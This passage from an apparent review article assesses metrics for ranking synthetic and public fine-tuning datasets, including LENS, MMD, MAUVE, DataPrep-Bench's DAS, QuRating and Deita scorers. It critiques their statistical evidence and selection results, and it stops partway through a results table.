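| Images: set 1 | −0.28 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| Images: set 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
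| Images: set 3 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Web navigation | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The researchers also simulate a developer choosing a dataset. They take the three datasets that a metric ranks highest, average the results of the students trained on each, and compare this with the average across all candidate datasets.

| Task | All candidates | LENS | Proxy-A-Distance | MMD | Distance to medoids | MAUVE |
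|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (F1) | 49.6 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Text-to-SQL (% correct) | 37.8 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| Images (reciprocal rank) | 56.9 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| Web navigation (% completed) | 25.8 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 |

The sentiment task provides the best evidence because it has the most datasets, 32. With that many, a correlation needs to be about 0.35 to be significant. LENS only just exceeds this threshold, while the embedding measures exceed it easily. The gap is wider by Pearson correlation, which is 0.26 for LENS and 0.85 for distance to medoids.

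This result seems to conflict with RoSE, in which Cegin and colleagues found that average distance between samples was a poor guide for choosing generators, including on sentiment. The prompts may explain the difference. A prompt that supplies stock names and background knowledge probably yields more varied and more realistic data than a bare request for headlines, so distance to medoids could do well by separating good prompts from poor ones. The 32 datasets are also not fully independent, since each prompt accounts for four of them.

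On text-to-SQL, LENS does about as well as the embedding measures on rank correlation, but it has the lowest average Pearson correlation, at 0.43 against 0.53 to 0.70 for the others. Each database has only eight datasets, so a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.71 to be significant. Three correlations do, two for MMD and one for MAUVE.

The study's best-known result also comes from this task. Chen and Zhong write in the abstract that choosing the top three datasets raises text-to-SQL accuracy from 30.4% to 38.4% on average, and they repeat the gain of about 8 points on their project page. But those figures are for the app-store database alone, which has 60 questions, so 8 points is about five questions. On that database, MMD and MAUVE reached 38.4%, while LENS reached 33.8%. Over all three databases, the gains range from 4.2 points for LENS and Proxy-A-Distance to 6 points for MAUVE, which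 is still useful for a few seconds of computing.

The image results are hard to interpret for any metric. The students' scores are mean reciprocal ranks, in which an image counts as 1 if the student ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. With five classes, random guessing would average 45.7 on the table's scale, and the students average only 56.9. Each set also has only six datasets, so a correlation must reach 0.81 to be significant, and even MMD's 0.66 on set 1 falls short. Choosing a dataset by MMD on that set improved the result by just 0.1.

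### Does LENS do better on complex tasks?

Chen and Zhong's main argument for LENS is that it does best on complex tasks, where a single vector may not capture what matters. For the Wolfram Alpha website, for example, a rubric distinguished a dataset of mostly data look-ups, such as phases of the moon, from one that emphasised applied problems. They also wrote that LENS with the 32B judge was the only metric with a positive correlation and a top-three gain on every task and split. That is wrong for the first set of images, where the correlation is −0.28 and the top three averaged 56.4, compared with 57.2 for all candidates.

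The evidence for an advantage on complex tasks therefore comes only from web navigation, where LENS has the highest correlation, 0.15. With 65 datasets, a metric unrelated to performance would typically have a correlation about 0.13 away from zero, so 0.15 could easily be due to chance. LENS also shows no advantage when used to choose datasets. It improved the average by 0.5 points, or about three of the 557 tasks. MAUVE improved it by the same amount and MMD by the most, 0.7 points, although both had slightly negative correlations (−0.02 for MMD). The gains are therefore probably noise.

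The web datasets may have differed too little in quality to rank. The researchers took existing synthetic data for each website and divided them at random into five parts of 54 to 80 tasks. The parts come from the same generator and the same method, so they differ only by chance. Each site has 41 to 46 test tasks, so one task changes a student's result by more than 2 percentage points. No metric could be expected to rank such datasets well, so the experiment is equally weak evidence that the embedding measures fail and that LENS succeeds. A fairer test would compare web data from several generators or prompts, as the sentiment task did with headlines.

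### Changing the judge and the rubric

Chen and Zhong repeated the LENS scoring with judges from other families. The table shows Spearman correlations with raw marks and with corrected ones.

| Judge | Sentiment, raw | Sentiment, corrected | SQL, raw | SQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
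| Granite 8B | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Granite 4.0 32B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

The correction helped most judges on text-to-SQL but lowered the correlation for six of eight on sentiment, in some cases by a lot. Chen and Zhong suggest that strong models are already well calibrated on simple tasks, so the correction only adds noise. That doesn't explain Ministral 8B, a small model whose correlation fell by almost half. Results were also mixed in the main experiment, where the correction lowered the 32B judge's correlation on two of the three databases and one of the three sets of images. A developer without labelled data can't tell whether to apply the correction.

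Larger judges usually did better. With corrected marks, the larger Qwen, Granite and Gemma judges had higher correlations than the smaller judges from the same families in five of six comparisons. But GPT-4.1, probably the most capable of the eight judges, had the lowest corrected correlation on sentiment, so a stronger judge may not be enough to match the embedding measures.

Qwen models wrote half of the sentiment and text-to-SQL datasets in the table, and a Qwen judge might favour them. Chen and Zhong conclude that such bias is minimal because other judges give similar results, but the results aren't very similar. With corrected marks, Qwen2.5-32B has the highest correlation on both tasks, but with raw marks on sentiment, five of the six non-Qwen judges have higher correlations than both Qwen judges. Neither result shows whether the Qwen judges are biased, because favouring Qwen's data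 would raise the correlation if those data trained better students and lower it if they trained worse ones. A direct test would compare the scores that Qwen and other judges give to the same Qwen datasets.

On sentiment, using a rubric raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25 for the 7B judge and from 0.32 to 0.38 for the 32B judge. The rubric's length seems to matter more. For the 7B judge on sentiment, the correlation was 0.14 with 5 points per list, 0.25 with 10 and −0.06 with 15. On text-to-SQL, it was 0.38 with 5 points, 0.33 with 10 and 0.23 with 15. One sentence in the judge's prompt can change the correlation by a similar amount. When the researchers told judges to answer "unsure" for headlines that looked invented, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for Ministral 8B and fell from 0.25 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B.

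Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between draws of real samples. On sentiment, the standard deviation over the five draws was 0.23 for the corrected 7B judge and 0.09 for the 32B judge, but 0.02 for MMD. On text-to-SQL, it was 0.22 for the 32B judge and 0.04 for MMD. A developer has only one sample of real data, so they could easily get a correlation of 0.25 or 0.65 when the average is 0.46.

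### More data, and combinations of metrics

More real samples generally improved the rankings. On text-to-SQL, going from 25 real questions to 50 raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.16 to 0.59 for Proxy-A-Distance, from 0.40 to 0.57 for MMD and from 0.23 to 0.67 for MAUVE. LENS also reached 0.57. However, MAUVE's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.32 on the app-store database.

In the same comparison, the reported correlations for distance to medoids are negative and about as large as the positive ones in the main results. One set of signs must be wrong, because the metric doesn't use real samples and so their number can't have reversed the correlations. The positive signs are more plausible, since the datasets the metric ranked highest produced better students on all three databases.

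On sentiment, LENS needed more real data than the embedding measures did. Its correlation fell from 0.38 with 200 real headlines to −0.13 with 100, while the correlations for distance to medoids and the other embedding measures barely changed.

The metrics had more serious problems with larger synthetic datasets. When Chen and Zhong merged the sentiment datasets in groups of four, the correlation for distance to medoids went from 0.68 to −0.81. The correlations for Proxy-A-Distance, MMD and MAUVE also turned negative, while the correlation for LENS with the 32B judge fell only from 0.38 to 0.30. Chen and Zhong take this as a sign that LENS is more robust. But if the groups don't overlap, merging leaves only eight datasets, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.30 from no relationship. The reversal for distance to medoids is harder to attribute to chance. Merging mixes prompts and generators,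 so it may remove the differences that made spread a good predictor among the original datasets.

The researchers then tried 7,776 weighted combinations of the five metrics. The best raised the Spearman correlation from 0.68 to 0.72 on sentiment and from 0.65 to 0.89 on the movies database, and they conclude that developers should combine metrics. The movies result is not good evidence for this, because they chose the weights and measured the correlation on the same eight datasets. An ordinary regression on five columns of random numbers would account for 5/7 of the variance in eight results on average. These combinations are less flexible because their weights can't be negative, but a search through thousands of them would still find some high correlations by luck. On sentiment, where luck matters less, LENS had no weight in the combinations with the highest rank correlation.

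LENS is also slower than most of the alternatives. Scoring one dataset of 999 headlines took about 6 seconds with MMD or distance to medoids and 8 with Proxy-A-Distance, mostly to compute the embeddings. LENS took 91 seconds with the 7B judge and 271 with the 32B judge, and MAUVE took 113. Elsewhere, Chen and Zhong report about 15 seconds per dataset for the 32B judge on an H200, a faster graphics processor, but the hardware probably doesn't explain all of the eighteenfold difference. All these times are short compared with fine-tuning a language model on each candidate. On the sentiment task, scoring mainly saves labeling, because XGBoost trains quickly on a thousand headlines.

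LENS looks better at choosing single samples than at ranking whole datasets. The researchers pooled the sentiment datasets, which left 29,235 different headlines, and used each metric to pick the best 333 for each of the three sentiment labels. A student trained on the headlines chosen by LENS with the 7B judge reached an F1 of 54.8, compared with 50.5 for the three whole datasets that the same version of LENS ranked highest. Proxy-A-Distance reached 55.9, MMD 53.2 and MAUVE 52.7. As with the reasoning solutions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, how well a metric ranked datasets was a poor guide to how well it chose samples. The average of 49.6 for whole datasets is a weak baseline for these selections, because a random 999 headlines from the pool would mix four generators and eight kinds of prompt, and might well beat that average without any scoring.

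## Predicting the value of public training sets in six domains

Chen and Zhong ranked datasets that all served the same task, but developers also have to choose among public training sets made for many different purposes. Liang and colleagues built part of DataPrep-Bench to test whether a metric can guide that choice. They score public fine-tuning sets with 18 metrics, fine-tune three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3) on each set, and calculate the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the fine-tuned models' results. Many of the sets are synthetic. For example, WizardLM contains instructions that a language model rewrote to be harder, and UltraChat contains conversations that a model generated from sampled topics and roles.

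| Domain | Candidate sets | On-topic sets | Reference set | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 14 | 6 | Infinity-Instruct | MMLU-Redux |
| Mathematics | 10 | 3 | ODA-Math-460k | Seven, including GSM8K and AIME 2024 |
| Science | 9 | 2 | Logics-STEM | Seven, including GPQA and ChemBench |
| Medicine | 8 | 1 | ReasonMed | Three, including MedMCQA |
| Finance | 8 | 1 | Fin-o1 | Three, including XFinBench |
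| Law | 8 | 1 | DISC-Law-SFT | LegalBench and LexGLUE |

The off-topic candidates are the same seven general-purpose sets in each of the five specialised domains, and the eight specialised sets in general text. Liang and colleagues included off-topic candidates because they expected on-topic sets alone to produce results too close together for a stable correlation.

### Distilled scorers and a distance

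Of the 18 metrics, the ones based on a language model's judgements all use distilled scorers rather than a freshly prompted LLM judge. QuRating provides four, which rate writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. FineWeb-Edu also rates educational value, and Deita has one scorer for quality and one for the complexity of instructions.

QuRating and FineWeb-Edu were trained to rate web documents, but here they are used to rate instructions and answers. Their rubrics also contain nothing specific to medicine or law. If their scores predict downstream performance poorly, scores from a current model with a rubric for clinical reasoning might still predict it well.

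Liang and colleagues designed one of the metrics themselves, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS). It is an embedding-based measure that compares 5,000 random samples from a candidate with a reference set from the target domain:

DAS = −MMD(candidate, reference set)

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a closer match. The test questions would be the ideal reference, but using them would let the test data influence the choice of training data. The researchers instead use another public training set from the domain, so DAS is reliable only to the extent that this set resembles the tests.

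Suppose the reference set is 0.2 away from the tests, candidate A is 0.3 away from the reference set and candidate B is 0.4 away. MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so A is between 0.1 and 0.5 away from the tests, and B between 0.2 and 0.6. B could be closer to the tests even though A has the higher DAS.

### Results by domain

The table gives the absolute value of the average correlation over the three base models, for DAS and ten other metrics, so it doesn't show whether a metric gives better datasets higher or lower scores. The correlations are positive for DAS in the first four domains and for required expertise in mathematics and science. An asterisk marks an average that is too small for all three base models to have agreed on the sign.

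| Metric | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18* | 0.36 |
| QuRating: required expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23* | 0.24* |
| QuRating: writing style | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.04* | 0.01* | 0.16 | 0.40* |
| QuRating: facts and trivia | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13* | 0.44 | 0.21* | 0.37* |
| QuRating: educational value | 0.09* | 0.10* | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18* | 0.31* |
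| FineWeb-Edu | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13* | 0.31* |
| Deita quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10* | 0.63 | 0.16* | 0.04* |
| Deita complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28* |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Lexical variety (MTLD) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

DAS has the largest average correlation in general text, mathematics and medicine, and in science it ties with required expertise. For single base models, 11 of its 12 correlations in these four domains are significant. The exception is Qwen in science, at 0.53. In finance and law, its correlation is not significant for any base model.

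The finance result shows what an asterisk means. The correlations for DAS have absolute values of 0.18 for Qwen, 0.57 for Llama and 0.14 for Mistral. They would average 0.30 if all three had the same sign, but the average is 0.18 because Qwen's sign is the opposite of the other two. So for at least one base model, the datasets that DAS favoured tended to produce worse results.

Liang and colleagues call this problem sign inconsistency. It is worse than a weak correlation, because a developer who follows a metric with the wrong sign will tend to choose bad data rather than choosing more or less at random. The sign differs between base models in at least 31 of the 108 combinations of metric and domain, and 18 of those are in finance and law.

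Many of the reversals involve correlations near zero, where noise can easily change the sign, but some are larger. In law, the correlations for Deita's quality score have sizes of 0.46 for Qwen, 0.59 for Llama and 0.24 for Mistral, but Llama's has the opposite sign to the other two, so the three nearly cancel. Llama's sign is also reversed in law for the reward model, FineWeb-Edu, three of the four QuRating scores and PairQual, another distilled quality scorer.

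These scores depend only on the data, so they are identical for all three base models. Seven of them reverse for the same model, probably because the datasets ranked differently for Llama than for Qwen and Mistral. Improving the scorer wouldn't solve that problem, because any metric computed from the data alone ranks the datasets in the same order for every base model.

### Four attributes from one scorer

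The four QuRating scores are a fairly clean test of whether the choice of attribute matters, because one model produces all of them and learned each from the same judge's comparisons of the same kind of text. Required expertise has a correlation of 0.69 in mathematics and 0.72 in science, while educational value has only 0.10 and 0.18. A developer who chose educational value because it sounds like a good property for training data would have learned almost nothing about which mathematics set to use.

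An attribute's name doesn't reliably indicate how well its scores predict performance either. FineWeb-Edu and QuRating both rate educational value, but in mathematics their absolute correlations are 0.60 and 0.10. They used different judges and prompts, and FineWeb-Edu's judge rated texts on a scale, while QuRating's compared pairs of texts.

The required-expertise rating may predict performance well partly because it reflects a set's subject. Competition problems demand more prior knowledge than everyday conversations, so the rating could separate mathematics sets from general ones without distinguishing good mathematics data from bad. In law, where the single on-topic set presumably also demands expertise, the sign of the relationship between the rating and performance differs between base models.

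Liang and colleagues write that the rating does well in mathematics and science but collapses in general text and medicine. The size of the correlation does fall in general text, to 0.32. In medicine it is 0.65, about the same as in mathematics, so "collapses" fairly describes the result there only if the rating favoured the worse medical datasets.

### Detecting the topic

The mixture of on-topic and off-topic sets creates a more general problem. Suppose seven general-purpose sets produce medical results of 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45 and 46, and the one medical set produces 55. A metric that gives the medical set a 1 and every other set a 0 has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with these results, although it can't rank the other seven at all. The correlation is significant even with only eight datasets. The Spearman correlation would be only 0.58, because it depends on the order of the results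 and not on how far ahead the medical set is.

DAS is well suited to detecting a dataset's topic. When the reference set is medical, a medical candidate's embeddings will almost certainly be closer to the reference set's than those of general conversations. But a developer who needs medical data can usually see which sets are medical without a metric, and needs help choosing among them. DataPrep-Bench can't test that choice in medicine, finance or law, where there is only one on-topic set, and it has just two on-topic sets in science and three in mathematics.

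A useful control would be the correlation for the topic label itself (1 for on-topic, 0 for off-topic). Liang and colleagues don't report it, so it is unclear how much DAS adds to the label. Chen and Zhong's experiments suggest that MMD is a weaker guide when all the candidates are on-topic. Their Spearman correlations for MMD averaged only 0.34, although the two studies used different encoders, tasks and kinds of correlation.

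DAS was also the only metric that used the reference sets for information about the target domain. The distilled scorers rated every sample without information about its intended use. Liang and colleagues left out LESS, which selects samples by their estimated influence on a target task, partly because it requires knowing the task in advance. That objection partly applies to DAS, since someone has to choose a suitable reference set for each domain.

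In mathematics, the reference set may also contain information about training results. The paper that introduced ODA-Math-460k describes using OpenDataArena, a benchmark of training sets, to build better ones. If the developers chose sources that had already done well on mathematics tests, a candidate that resembles their set is likely to do well too. This is a legitimate way to choose data, but DAS would then reflect information from earlier training experiments.

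### Finance and law

No metric predicts well in both finance and law. Superfiltering, which uses differences in prediction error between a weaker and a stronger language model, has the highest average in finance, 0.67, but averages only 0.21 in mathematics and 0.07 in science. MTLD, which measures only vocabulary variety, has the highest average in law, 0.52.

Liang and colleagues blame the candidate pools, because a single on-topic set among seven off-topic ones leaves DAS little variation to work with. But the medical pool also has one on-topic set and the same seven off-topic ones, and DAS reached 0.77 there. Their other explanation is that general text embeddings represent professional conventions in finance and law poorly, which is plausible but untested.

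Language may be part of the problem in law. DISC-Law-SFT, the reference set, and Lawyer-Llama, the only on-topic candidate, both consist mainly of Chinese legal material, while LegalBench and LexGLUE test English-language law. A candidate that closely resembles the reference set could therefore prepare a model poorly for the tests. A developer using DAS for an American law firm would need a reference set of American legal tasks.

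The small number of datasets in each domain makes the exact ranking of metrics uncertain. For a single correlation of 0.77 with eight datasets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.96. Using three base models doesn't triple the number of datasets, because each metric gives a dataset the same score whichever base model is used. With 18 metrics, six domains and three base models, there are 324 correlations, and about 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if every metric were useless.

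One result in law looks like such an accident. Task2Vec, which summarises a dataset as a single vector, has a correlation of magnitude 0.91 for Mistral but only 0.12 for Qwen and Llama, whose correlations have opposite signs.

Speed isn't a clear reason to prefer DAS either. DAS took about 306 seconds per dataset, while QuRating produced all four of its scores in 85 seconds. Liang and colleagues call DAS the fastest option that works, but QuRating's expertise score matched DAS in science.

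### Perplexity and length in larger comparisons

Perplexity has a moderate correlation in all six domains, from 0.31 in law to 0.63 in mathematics, and its sign is the same across base models. A larger training study gives more support for using perplexity. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, trained 1,070 models. Their main comparison covers ten base models and ten English datasets, with 1,000 samples from each dataset and 12 tests.

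Harada and colleagues found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger improvements. Embedding similarity between the training data and the test questions predicted improvement less well, which seems to conflict with the success of DAS. But they also found that mathematics data helped most on mathematics tests and code data on code tests. DAS benefits from this effect because every domain in DataPrep-Bench has its own candidates, tests and reference set.

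The perplexity result also has a weakness, because three of the ten datasets are parts of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that lowered performance on most tests. Any metric that separated FLAN from the other seven sets would therefore correlate well with the results, just as a topic detector does in DataPrep-Bench. In the same study, LIMA, which people curated, brought no substantial gains over the synthetic Alpaca and UltraChat sets at the same size, which is a reason to doubt that careful human selection guarantees useful data.

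*OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares far more datasets. It covers over 120 public training sets and 22 tests, with more than 600 training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Unlike DataPrep-Bench, it includes ratings from prompted LLM judges among its metrics. It also scores the instructions separately from the full samples.

The complexity of the instructions predicted results poorly. Response length was the strongest positive signal, particularly in mathematics and science, ahead of the judges' ratings of clarity, coherence and correctness. For code, however, concise answers tended to do better. Ratings had also failed to track results for code in AgoraBench.

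Length may be a proxy for other differences between the datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, average mathematics performance rose from about 35 for sets released in 2023 to about 56 for those from the third quarter of 2025. The team attributes the improvement to synthetic step-by-step reasoning. Newer sets with longer answers therefore probably also have stronger generators and better-chosen problems.

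The datasets are also not fully independent of one another. The team traced the sources of 70 leading sets and found 411 connected datasets with 941 links between them. Some contain test questions. Big-Math-RL-Verified, for example, includes problems from Omni-MATH, one of the platform's own tests. A student may do well on a test because its training set included the questions, and a judge rating clarity or correctness could not detect this.

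### When synthetic data lower performance

In the second part of DataPrep-Bench, Liang and colleagues generated the training data themselves, using twelve methods to turn the same source texts, mostly textbooks, into questions and answers. Two methods were fixed workflows, three were direct prompts to a language model, and seven were agents that worked through the texts step by step. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each resulting dataset together with Dolly-15k, a general instruction set, and compared them with models trained on Dolly-15k alone.

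The table shows how many of the twelve synthetic datasets lowered the average result in each domain.

| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 5 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 12 |
| Science | 12 | 12 |
| Medicine | 9 | 0 |
| Finance | 10 | 0 |
| Law | 5 | 0 |

Adding synthetic data lowered the result in 84 of 144 cases. The same dataset often helped one student and harmed the other. For example, the finance data that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from a direct prompt lowered Qwen's average from 57.8 to 44.4 but raised Llama's from 15.1 to 28.4. No single rating of that dataset could have predicted both changes.

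Some of the harm probably comes from how the model formats its answers rather than what it knows. On MMLU-STEM, a test with four options per question, Llama scored 25.3% after training on Dolly-15k and 5.6% after one of the workflows added its science data. Random guessing would give 25%, so the second model must often have failed to answer in a form the test could score. A judge that only checked the facts in the added data could miss this effect.

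The methods also produced very different amounts of data, from 249 samples to over 350,000, so extra training may have contributed to the losses. It can't explain all of them, since in science sets of 2,480 and 352,663 samples each lowered the results of both students. Liang and colleagues argue that surface-level quality metrics would have rated the harmful data highly, but they don't report any metric's scores for these datasets, so the claim is untested.

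## Training on the highest-scored samples

Public datasets and competing generators differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a score correlates with their downstream results. Training one student model on the highest-scored samples in a pool and another on the same number of random ones, as in the DS2 experiments, removes most of these differences. This comparison also matches the choice developers face when they filter data.

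Training on samples above one cut-off can improve a student even if the score isn't informative over its whole range. Suppose 30% of the samples in a pool are garbled, and a judge gives all of them low scores but assigns higher scores to the rest at random. A student trained on the top tenth will probably beat one trained on a random tenth, because about 30% of the random samples are garbled. But the top tenth is no better than the next tenth, so a developer who raises the cut-off discards good data without improving the quality of what remains. Detecting this requires training several students on samples above different cut-offs, and preferably another on the lowest-scored samples.

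### Complexity and quality scores for instructions

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind to build Deita, a family of chat models. They selected from two pools, both containing a lot of synthetic data. The stronger pool has about 300,000 samples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT, and the weaker one has 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. For each measure, they selected the 6,000 samples with the highest values. They then trained LLaMA-1 13B on those samples and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

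Liu and colleagues trained two scorers on ChatGPT's scores, one for complexity and one for quality. For complexity, ChatGPT rewrote each of 2,000 instructions five times, making it harder each time, then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these scores. They trained the quality scorer the same way, using answers that ChatGPT had improved step by step. For comparison, they also had ChatGPT rate samples one at a time, but this was too expensive for the full pools, so they used random subsets of 50,000 samples.

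| How the 6,000 samples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Most #InsTag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| ChatGPT's complexity rating (from 50,000) | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| ChatGPT's accuracy rating (from 50,000) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Complexity scorer (from 50,000) | 5.73 | 5.29 |
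| Quality scorer (from 50,000) | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Complexity scorer (full pool) | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Quality scorer (full pool) | 6.19 | 5.67 |

ChatGPT's direct ratings did worse than random selection in all four comparisons. The distilled scorers did better, although their training scores also came from ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave most samples similar scores when it rated them one at a time, but picked up small differences when it saw six versions side by side.

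The cut-off also mattered. On the stronger pool, neither scorer beat random selection by more than 0.01 when selecting the top 12% of samples (6,000 of 50,000). Both beat it by about 0.4 when selecting the top 2% (6,000 of the full 300,000).

Selecting samples by high perplexity worked very badly because those samples tended to have very short responses. On the weaker pool, selecting the longest responses worked almost as well as using the quality scorer.

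These differences may be partly noise. In a separate comparison of diversity measures, random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.34 instead of 4.93. Unless the set-up changed, random sampling alone can shift the result by nearly as much as the scorers did. The complexity scorer also sums its scores over every turn of a conversation, so a dull five-turn conversation can outrank an excellent single answer. Since MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations, some of that scorer's gain may come from selecting longer conversations.

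On the stronger pool, selecting for diversity alone helped about as much as selecting by either score. Choosing samples for their distance from those already chosen, without rating them, raised the result from 5.82 to 6.17. The final Deita method combines diversity with both scores. Its best-known result is an MT-Bench score of 7.22 for Mistral 7B after training on 6,000 samples, similar to the scores of models trained on over ten times as much data. But those models came from other developers and differed in more than data selection.

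### Four attributes, and the cost of taking only the top

Wettig and colleagues tested their four QuRating attributes on a larger scale, though on ordinary web text, books and code rather than synthetic data. They selected 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion in different ways, keeping the proportions of web pages, books and other sources the same each time. They trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged its results on ten tests of reading comprehension, common sense and knowledge.

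They suspected that taking only the top-rated texts would leave too little variety, so they also tried weighted sampling, where the probability of drawing a text with rating s is proportional to exp(s/τ). The ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so with τ = 2, a text rated one standard deviation above another is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as likely to be picked on each draw. As τ approaches 0, the method selects only the top texts, and as τ grows very large, it approaches random selection. Reversing the sign of the ratings favours low-rated texts instead.

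| Texts selected | Writing style | Facts and trivia | Educational value | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated only | 41.9 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Weighted towards low ratings (τ = 2) | 45.1 | 45.0 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Weighted towards high ratings (τ = 2) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Highest-rated only | 43.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 43.9 |

Educational value was the most useful attribute. Selecting for it gained 1.8 points over random selection, about as much as training on 50% more random text, which scored 46.8. Results improved as the selection moved towards higher ratings but then levelled off, and training on only the top-rated texts was no better than training on the weighted sample. Writing style was almost no use for selection. Training on only the best-written or only the worst-written texts produced weaker models than training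 on random text, and mild weighting in either direction made no real difference.

A gain of half a point could easily be noise. Wettig and colleagues also trained two models on the random selection with the texts roughly sorted by required expertise, one from low to high and the other from high to low. Both beat the model trained on the same texts in shuffled order, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. The researchers conclude that the order of training helps, but variation between runs explains the gains at least as well, since opposite orders gave nearly the same result.

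The ranking of attributes is nearly the reverse of the one in DataPrep-Bench, where the same scorer's ratings of required expertise predicted results in mathematics and science far better than its ratings of educational value. Here, training on only the texts that required the most expertise lowered the average score by a point. DataPrep-Bench compared whole fine-tuning sets for specialised subjects, whereas these models were trained from scratch and given general tests. An attribute's usefulness evidently depends on what the model still has to learn.

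The effect of training on only the highest-scored texts also depends on the test. Selecting the top texts for educational value raised the result on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 57.5 to 66.6, but lowered the result on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, from 68.6 to 66.4. Selecting the top texts for required expertise lowered the PIQA result much more, to 57.8. Weighted sampling by educational value raised the ARC-Easy result less, to 60.7, but improved all ten results.

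Selecting only the top-rated texts reduced variety. The researchers computed each model's perplexity (lower is better) on unseen text from the whole corpus. Perplexity was 8.96 for the model trained on randomly selected texts, 8.90 to 8.93 for those trained on weighted selections, and 10.5 to 11.5 for those trained only on top-rated texts. The researchers also applied the ratings to personal and company web pages labeled with the writer's occupation. Selecting the top tenth by required expertise kept 66% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and almost none by wedding planners, whereas a random tenth would keep about 10% for any occupation. Weighted sampling kept 22% of the postdoctoral fellows' pages.

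For a single model of this size, scoring the corpus used more compute than it saved. Scoring took 520 GPU-hours and each training run took 200, so training on 50% more random text would have added only about 100 GPU-hours. But the ratings can be reused, and scoring would be a small part of the compute needed for a much larger model.

### Rules written by a language model

Wettig and colleagues chose their four attributes themselves, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the criteria. GPT-4 writes 50 rules based on a description of the data and the task. Llama 3 8B then scores 10,000 samples from 0 to 1 on each rule. Many of the rules overlap, so the method keeps ten whose scores follow different patterns across the samples.

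Different rules are useful because a sample's final score is the average of its marks. If the error in each rule's marks has a variance of 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the error in the average of ten marks has a variance of 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55, and most of the benefit of using ten rules is lost.

The researchers choose the ten with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours sets of dissimilar items. The similarities between the rules' columns form a matrix, and the probability of picking a set is proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the matrix. For two columns of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, the determinant is 1 − c². A pair with a similarity of 0.9 has a determinant of 0.19 and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 has 0.99, so the procedure is about five times as likely to choose the second pair.

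The procedure computes similarities from the raw marks, without subtracting each rule's average. A column of high marks is a longer vector and gives a larger determinant, so the procedure also favours lenient rules. In practice it still chose less correlated rules than random draws did. A more serious problem is that a rule can be independent of the others but irrelevant. For example, the number of commas might be unrelated to every other criterion and also to a text's value. Giving GPT-4 the task description reduces this risk, but the selection step doesn't check for relevance.

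Li and colleagues then used each method to choose 20,000 texts from a million, again mostly web text. They trained Pythia-1B on the chosen texts for general tests, film reviews and medicine, and Llama 3 8B for mathematics and code.

| Selection | General | Film reviews | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 44.5 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
| Random | 42.5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
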